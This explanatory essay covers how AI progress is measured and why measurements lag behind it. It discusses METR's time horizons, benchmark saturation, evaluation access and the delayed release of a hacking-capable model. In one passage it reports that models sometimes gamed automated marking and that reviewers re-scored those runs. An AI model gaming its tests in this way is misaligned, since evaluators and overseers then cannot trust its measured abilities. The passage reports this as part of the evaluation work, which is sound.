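# How well markets and regulators can measure AI progress as it speeds up

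## What is being measured, and who needs to know?

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from large amounts of text, images and other data. People use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the strongest models and release new versions every few months. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was a frontier model in February 2026, but by April Anthropic had a much more capable one.

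A developer needs to know what an AI model can do to decide whether to sell it, a bank to decide whether to rely on it, a fund to value a share in the developer, and a government to decide whether a law applies. All of them work from earlier measurements, often of an earlier model. This would hardly matter if models improved slowly. To see how much it matters when they improve fast, we have to distinguish several things that people usually group together as "AI progress".

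### Capability and what stands in for it

Capability means what an AI system can do when somebody uses it well. Nobody can observe it directly, but test scores are evidence of it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the relationship clearly by assigning each model one hidden number for its capability, C, similar to a chess player's Elo rating, and each test a difficulty, d, and a slope, s. The score is an S-shaped function of s × (C − d). A model far below the test's difficulty scores about zero, or whatever guessing earns, and a model far above it scores close to 100%. The score rises appreciably with capability only between these extremes, so two models that both score 99% may differ greatly in capability without the test revealing it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is too simple, but the S-curve does not depend on that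 simplification.

What people get out of a model at work is a separate quantity. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that benchmark trends imply a model can finish with the length that OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Such a gap may come partly from how people use the models and partly from test tasks being tidier than office work.

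Revenue is an even less direct measure of capability, because it depends on release. According to a comment Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A model the general public can't buy brings in no revenue from them, however capable it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the developer's tests of the model, gives the jump in capability as the reason for keeping it off general sale.

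### Benchmark, evaluation, elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For years the usual one was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to computer science to law. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, against 25% for random guessing, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

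Evaluation is the wider term and covers any organised attempt to find out what a model can do. One example is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to recover, and then on simulated multi-step attacks. The model did better than its predecessors on both, and improved more on the simulated attacks.

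Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and computing time that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before the main test, staff try the new model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps) and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main runs, they check that the model was allowed enough tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write. Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's observation that in the British test of Mythos Preview, results improved as the institute used more tokens. A score from an evaluation that uses few tokens therefore shows the least the model can do, but it does not establish an upper bound, a level of ability that the evidence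 shows the model does not exceed.

### From the laboratory to a decision

Mythos Preview can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The steps by which this ability moved from the laboratory to the outside world are unusually easy to date.

Nobody can name the day Mythos Preview came into existence. Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before letting staff use an early version widely. That use began on 24 February 2026. Mythos Preview was then an internal model, one that a developer has built and may be using but has not released. Anthropic's own tests revealed the model's hacking ability, and on 7 April the company announced the model and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Internal testing and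 the release decision together took 42 days from the start of internal use.

Release can take longer than that. In June, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Customers in Europe may wait even longer. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found higher regulatory barriers in the EU than in Britain, probably because of how EU authorities enforce and clarify data protection law.

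Outside testers often start before a model's release, and giving them more time makes their results better but later. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access periods that developers and testers have disclosed. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research, another testing group, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it would have needed much more time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such work. A developer that followed the code would get a better measurement but add about a month to the delay.

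Publication adds further delay. The British institute published on Mythos Preview within about a week of the announcement. METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, 73 days after internal use began, and noted that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR says that a full run takes at least one to two weeks and that there can be "a significant gap" before it publishes. It skips some models altogether. Published findings may also be incomplete. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

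Someone then has to work out what the number means. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares two versions of the same capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Outside estimates on the version run by the research group Epoch AI put Mythos Preview on the existing trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference and guessed that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding. The British institute had a similar problem with its own series. It cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, and then, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even that faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single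 jump.

Several decisions about Mythos Preview came before the measurements that would normally inform them. Traders acted on a leak of details about the new model on 27 March, when no test result was public. By mid-afternoon London time, Hargreaves Lansdown reported, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were each down between 5% and 6%, and Tenable was down 8.3%. The bank Berenberg told clients that day to expect "incremental advances"; eleven days later Anthropic's system card described "a striking leap". On the day the model was announced, before the British institute or METR had published a measurement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

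Formal oversight was slower. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by then Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for a month. The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took longer. It came out on 5 November and covered models as they stood on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

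### What each group needs to learn

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Failure on a dangerous task is weak evidence of safety if the model would have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Anthropic's safety policy sets one of its thresholds at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but said it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

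Corporate customers want to know whether the model can do their work reliably enough. A firm that processes invoices has little use for a 50% success rate. METR also publishes a figure for 80% success, but says that measuring 99% would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It warns that its tasks are mostly software work, cleaner than real jobs, and comparable to what a new hire without background knowledge could do. Staff's own estimates are not a reliable substitute for measurement. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts a METR trial in which software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were 19% slower. METR later estimated that the tools had begun to make developers about 20% faster.

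Investors are trying to estimate future cash flow, and capability is only one input. They also have to judge how long a lead will last, what customers will pay and whether the developer will be allowed to sell at all. The Star names Wall Street investors among the people who study METR's chart, which measures none of those things. The inputs are also hard to separate. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell on the day of the June news about GPT-5.6, but the same report said OpenAI might delay its stock market listing to 2027, so the fall cannot be attributed to the restricted release.

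A regulator must decide whether a duty applies to a particular model, and that decision must withstand a challenge from the company concerned. This favours triggers that are easy to verify, such as a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used in training. Such a trigger can be legally clear but only roughly indicate what the model can do. Enforcement can also begin well after a duty takes effect. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025, but the authorities could enforce them only from August 2026.

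### Measurement lag

Measurement lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when a given decision-maker has a usable measure of it. The lag depends on the decision-maker as much as on the model. Counting from 24 February, the public waited 42 days for Anthropic's own figures on Mythos Preview and 73 days for METR's, while Anthropic's staff had access to the model throughout.

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the measured quantity grows. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. For the rest, which include most of the longest tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a curve on which the chance of success p falls as the human time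 t rises: p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply the curve falls and h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, and a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

Suppose the horizon of the best models doubles every D months, and the latest available measure is L months old. The frontier has gone through L/D doublings since then, so

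true value today = reported value × 2^(L/D).

METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent doubling time of 3.6 months. A six-month-old measurement would therefore be too low by a factor of about 1.8 (2^(6/7)) at the older pace and about 3.2 (2^(6/3.6)) at the newer one. If the reported horizon was ten hours, the current horizon would be about 18 hours at the older pace and about 32 hours at the newer one.

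| Age of the measure | D = 7 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

Halving the doubling time squares the error factor. To keep that factor at 1.8 while the doubling time D fell from 7 months to 3.6, an evaluator would have to use measurements about three months old instead of six.

The formula needs a value for D, which is itself a measurement that goes out of date. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She started from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. Five hours grows in a year to about 16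 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and to about 50 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Her starting figure was recent, so most of the error came from the growth rate.

The formula also assumes the reported value is correct, but that value is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than the correction for six months' lag. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The ratio between the old value and the new one is more reliable than either value. Growth also comes in jumps with each new model, so the true factor on any given day may be well above or below the smooth curve.

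Equal multiples of task length do not mark equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling formula does not apply to other scales. An MMLU score of 90%, for example, cannot double. The index that Ho and colleagues built rose by about 0.6 units a year, so bringing a six-month-old reading up to date means adding about 0.3 units, which looks modest next to the effect of the same delay on task length.

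The factor carries over least of all to economic value. When the horizon goes from 16 hours to 32, a company whose jobs each take an hour may gain nothing, while an engineering firm with week-long projects may gain a great deal.

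## How fast is AI improving, and how certain is the estimate?

The usual single measure of the speed of AI progress is the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months in November 2026, but METR's data also yield doubling times from just under three months to more than six, depending on which tasks and years are included.

### From stopwatch to trend line

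The tasks that METR used for most of 2026 range from software chores that take a few seconds to projects that take more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to Fithian. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

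A program then marks each of the AI model's attempts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers re-score runs in which the model gamed the marking. METR fits the S-shaped curve given earlier, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), to the results. On this curve, the model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) fall by the same factor every time the human time doubles.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. That is a sixteenfold fall over four doublings of task length, so each doubling halves the odds. The odds are even after two doublings, so the 50% horizon is four hours. In the formula, h is 4 and b is 1, and p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/4) reproduces both success rates. The 80% horizon on the same curve is one hour.

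Suppose the developer releases a successor eight months later, with a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon has doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months. With many models, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Fithian points out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points to show exponential growth.

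Because real results never fall exactly on the curve, METR chooses the values of h and b that make a model's whole record of passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. To calculate the margin of error, it randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

Models usually pass or fail a given task consistently, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance at every task of that length. In one version of the data, GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected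 if the attempts had been independent. An evaluator therefore learns much less from running a model six times on one task than from running it once on each of six tasks. The precision of a horizon estimate depends mainly on the number of different tasks near that length.

The horizon estimate depends just as much on how long the tasks take people. If the 16-hour tasks in the example actually take people eight hours, the same passes and failures give a horizon of about 2.8 hours instead of four.

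### A new ruler and a new speed

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 57% and 35%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

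| Models in the trend | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its old scores for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. METR also switched testing software, but a comparison on the old tasks showed that this explained only a small part of the change. METR thinks the change probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. It considers the larger suite better, and the estimates for the newest models are more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

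The estimate depends more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. On the larger suite, the trend since 2023 implies about sevenfold growth in a year, and the trend since 2024 about seventeenfold. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months implies about tenfold growth, which lies between the two. That is roughly what one would have expected from the data available in January, so the November figure alone is not evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

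### The scarcity of long tasks

Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Long tasks are scarce because they are slow and expensive to build and time. This lack of data had become a serious problem by February 2026, because the task length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time had moved into this range. It mattered little while the best models failed at most of the long tasks.

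In a March research note, METR (2026) reanalysed its Opus 4.6 results using other reasonable modelling choices. Its standard estimate of the model's time horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding the minority of tasks with public descriptions cut that to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%, and fitting other curve shapes lowered them by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected a fitting error that made the curves too shallow and inflated some recent horizons. The correction reduced those horizons by up to 20%.

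A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few of these very easy tasks. The standard curve can fit such failures only by sloping gently, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted best and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

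The human times are noisy too. METR judged that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, so the noise probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. It still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

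Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, so "at least 16 hours" was a sensible way to report the result. A buyer or regulator could conclude that the model was very probably ahead of what METR had measured a year earlier, but could not tell from these tasks whether it was twice or five times as far ahead.

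*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November update added some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, and that models did worse where a task called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one work week. A 40-hour week is at the fast end of Cotra's January forecast. The comparison is loose because her forecast and the November figure are based on different tasks, and the length of the new long tasks is again an estimate.

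### Checking the doubling time

The doubling time is more reliable than any of the horizons used to calculate it. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would not change. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, in which the doubling time barely changed in any variation of the analysis. The intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%, even though the human times are noisy.

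METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a person who gives up after six hours doesn't affect the estimate of a task's length. One of these variations accounts for the failed attempts, which lengthens the estimates and raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's own correction for noise lowers the horizons by a similar amount. Without better data on people, there is little reason to prefer either adjustment, and it is reasonable to treat a published horizon as accurate to within about a factor of two.

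An error in task times that grows with task length would distort the estimated doubling time. Suppose the best horizon rose from 10 minutes to 10 hours in two years, doubling about every 4.1 months. If the 10-hour tasks really take five hours and the 10-minute figure is right, the doubling time becomes 4.9 months. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then be too short compared with those on the easy tasks, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. He could not test this, but METR has the data that would settle it.

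Fithian's reanalysis, published in October 2026, concerns the shape of METR's curve. The curve falls by the same factor for each doubling of task length, whether from two minutes to four or from eight hours to 16. METR (2026) had already conceded, in a January note on the limits of its method, that a more flexible curve would be better. The current curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

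Fithian replaced the fixed relationship with a spline, a flexible smooth curve, and used the same curve for all 26 AI models. A second version added item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, to estimate how hard each task is for AI from the record of which models passed it. The difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30, but it rises almost steadily outside that range. A small gain in ability can therefore extend a model's horizon across most of the two-to-30-minute range, which is why the tenfold steps mentioned earlier are unequal.

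The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the old one did on all 12 of Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, largely those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The finding is therefore mainly a reason to distrust the apparent size of some steps in 2023 and 2024, and Fithian does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours, where the old suite ended. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability.

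Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data and found that all four matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejects a curve that levels off, since nothing in the data yet shows where the levelling would begin. This is a good reason to use the exponential to update a six-month-old figure, but a weak reason to use it to predict how capable models will be in 2029.

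Even the correction for a six-month-old measurement depends on the choice of trend. The factor of 3.2 falls to 2.6 with version 1.1's trend since 2023 and rises to 4.1 with its trend since 2024.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index builds on the S-curve of Ho and colleagues, described earlier, and does not use data on how long tasks take humans. It can compare models even if they have not taken the same tests.

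For simplicity, this example uses slopes of one and gives an easy test a difficulty of 0. On the S-curve, an old model that scores 50% on this test has a capability of 0, and a newer model that scores 88% has a capability of 2. The newer model also scores 27% on a harder test. A model gets that score when its capability is one unit below the test's difficulty, so the harder test has a difficulty of 3. The newest model, which never took the easy test, scores 73% on the harder one. That score puts its capability one unit above the test's difficulty, at 4. The oldest and newest models are now on the same scale, although they have no test in common.

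Ho and colleagues estimated everything at once, from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Frontier models gained an average of 0.6 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also tested whether the method could detect an acceleration. In artificial data where the pace of progress suddenly doubled, it could reliably detect the change within two to three months. They add that real accelerations may be gradual, and that detecting those would require other methods. The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including that developers can easily tune models to particular ones.

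Combining tests in this way lets the index keep measuring progress when any one benchmark is saturated. But as Fithian observes, its units mean nothing outside the index. Nobody can put a price on 0.6 units, for example, as they can on an hour of a programmer's time.

### Does "faster" mean anything without natural units?

The Epoch index climbs in roughly a straight line, while the time horizon curves upwards ever more steeply. They cover largely the same models, and the two charts look much alike when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. We can't tell from the data which one shows the true shape of progress, because nobody has a way of checking that the step from 2 to 3 on either scale is as big as the step from 3 to 4.

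Taking hours literally as the unit of capability has strange consequences, even though they look more natural than a logarithmic scale. METR's version 1.1 estimate was 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Measured in hours, that one update added more capability than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was a little more than one doubling, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The logarithmic result sounds more plausible, but that judgment relies on the kind of intuition about AI that a scale was supposed to replace.

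The objection matters more for claims that progress has accelerated. Both the index and the time horizon show a faster pace from about 2024, but they may not be independent evidence, because they may share a flaw. Around that time, developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and benchmark makers released many new tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where such models do best. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If scores on the longer tasks rise more sharply with ability, a model that improves at a steady rate will seem to speed up as it moves from the first set to the second.

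The slopes in the Epoch index are meant to account for differences of this kind, but they do so only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, shifted or stretched. With other shapes, the ranking of the models would barely change, but the distances between them could, and any claim of acceleration depends on those distances.

This objection is partly right, but many of the claims that matter don't require a unit of capability. If the best models failed most four-hour tasks one year and pass most of them the next, that remains true however the scale is stretched. Fithian proposes plotting the chance of success at a few fixed task lengths against release date. Exponential growth is harder to read off such a chart, which critics of the exponential claim may consider an advantage. A lag in months doesn't require a unit of capability either. To say that a published result describes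 the frontier as it stood six months ago, we only need to know the order in which models reached that level and the dates.

Fithian's statistics also suggest that METR's chart may track models' ability at its software tasks, with hours as an approximate translation of that ability. When he rescaled the ability scores from his item-response model, they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than his own corrected horizons did. However, the scores and the published horizons come from the same test results, so the match can't show that ability at these tasks is general ability.

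The seam between short and longer tasks in METR's suite could explain one change of pace around 2024. It could not explain a new speed-up among models that had all moved past the short tasks, provided the longer tasks stayed the same and behaved evenly. That condition is hard to meet when evaluators have to keep adding harder tasks. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's own index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That ratio depends on how the index spaces its scores. With a different spacing, the same models and test results could give 1.5 or 2.5. A plain statement that models now pass tests they recently failed is less open to this objection.

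## Why do tests wear out faster than they can be replaced?

Evaluators have to keep adding harder tasks because each new generation of models scores near the maximum on the old ones. The evidence for this was mostly anecdotal until *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) checked 60 text benchmarks for saturation.

They put the usual definition of saturation in statistical terms. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest score that anyone seems able to get. If the scores are bunched well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, because a better model may still spread them out.

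### A saturation index

To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance alone could produce. Call the two scores s₁ and s₅, and the number of questions n. The expected noise in the gap is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

and the index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap s₁ − s₅ divided by SE. The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 when the gap is much larger than the noise. Anything from 0.7 up counts as high saturation. The index takes no account of the ceiling, so five models that all score 20% also get a high value.

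Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. The noise is about 9.5 percentage points, more than twice the 4-point gap, and the index is 0.84. If the fifth-best model had scored 72%, the index would be 0.05.

The study's formula divides by √n, rather than by n as the textbook formula does, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With n, the noise in the first example shrinks to 2.1 points and the index falls from 0.84 to 0.03, so the same scores go from highly saturated to hardly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to n across their data, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Their headline result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, is therefore less certain than their ranking of which benchmarks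 are more saturated than others.

The study also tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last. Keeping test questions private gave no measurable protection, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. There is stronger evidence that requiring open-ended answers doesn't help, because the 31 benchmarks that require them had saturated about as much as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice, and the two groups were of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last better than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Varied wording made no clear difference, and neither did a benchmark's popularity once the analysis accounted for age.

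A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the effect of size arises because having more questions lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. The effect of age is modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The 43% is worrying for anyone who relies on these tests, because it means a new benchmark is not much less likely to be saturated than an old one.

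Benchmarks written by experts did hold up better than others of the same age. One of the study's examples is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples. The original version no longer holds up, since five models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in October and November 2026 all score 98.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

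### Fourteen months of FrontierMath

Keeping a test's questions secret protects it against leaked answers, but not against models that have learned to do the work. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, had private questions, expert authors and no multiple choice, and its harder problems could take a specialist several days. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. On 12 September 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that every problem had now been solved by at least one model and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the model that saturated the tier, gives a score of 97.6%, which is all but one of the 41 private problems.

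Most of the rise came in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% early in the year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% a few months later.

The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and dropped another seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Models may have been unable to score on some of those 19 problems in the old version. Even if they could score on none of them, 5% on the old set would equal only about 8% on the 31 sound problems, so the revision explains very little of the rise in scores.

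Leaked answers could also have inflated OpenAI's scores, because the company paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if leaked answers had helped.

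Tier 4 was not saturated in September according to the index of Akhtar and colleagues. The five models' scores in OpenAI's launch table range from 73.2% to 97.6%, which gives an index of about 0.18. Epoch evidently used "saturated" to mean that the test had no room left for the next model. Both senses are useful, because Tier 4 could still help someone choose between the models on sale in September but could no longer show how big the next jump was.

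### Why the next test is late

Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, with two timed human attempts at each. The attempts would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, which would cost just over $1 million at about $313 an hour, including recruitment and checking. METR counts only successful attempts, so if half of them failed, it would need twice as many hours, and the total would reach $1 million at about $156 an hour. Writing the tasks would cost extra.

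A million dollars is a small sum for the companies that build frontier models, and time is the harder constraint. With enough people, all the attempts could run at the same time and finish in about a week. But somebody first has to design each task, write the marking scheme, try it out, find and fix the loopholes, and try it again. These steps have to happen in order, so a bigger budget shortens them only a little.

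A new test's useful life depends on the pace of progress. A set of tasks four times as long as the best current model can manage might take nine months to build. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, it reaches that length after 14 months, and the test has five months of useful life. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches that length after about seven months, and the test is out of date about two months before it is published. The builders could make the tasks longer, but longer tasks take more time to write, time and check.

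Writing tests faster risks introducing more errors. Even FrontierMath, which specialists had written and vetted, needed a revision in June, when Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected Tier 4 then lasted three months.

In some fields, the material needed to build new tests is also scarce. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty, and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A frontier AI company told him not to worry, since its model could find new ones using the open internet.

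Other outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Larger tests were using so much computing that good security benchmarks were becoming too expensive. Testers often shared a single connection to the model and reached its usage cap before they could finish a thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed most of these problems to developers granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. More funding would pay for the computing, but testers would still depend on developers' goodwill for access.

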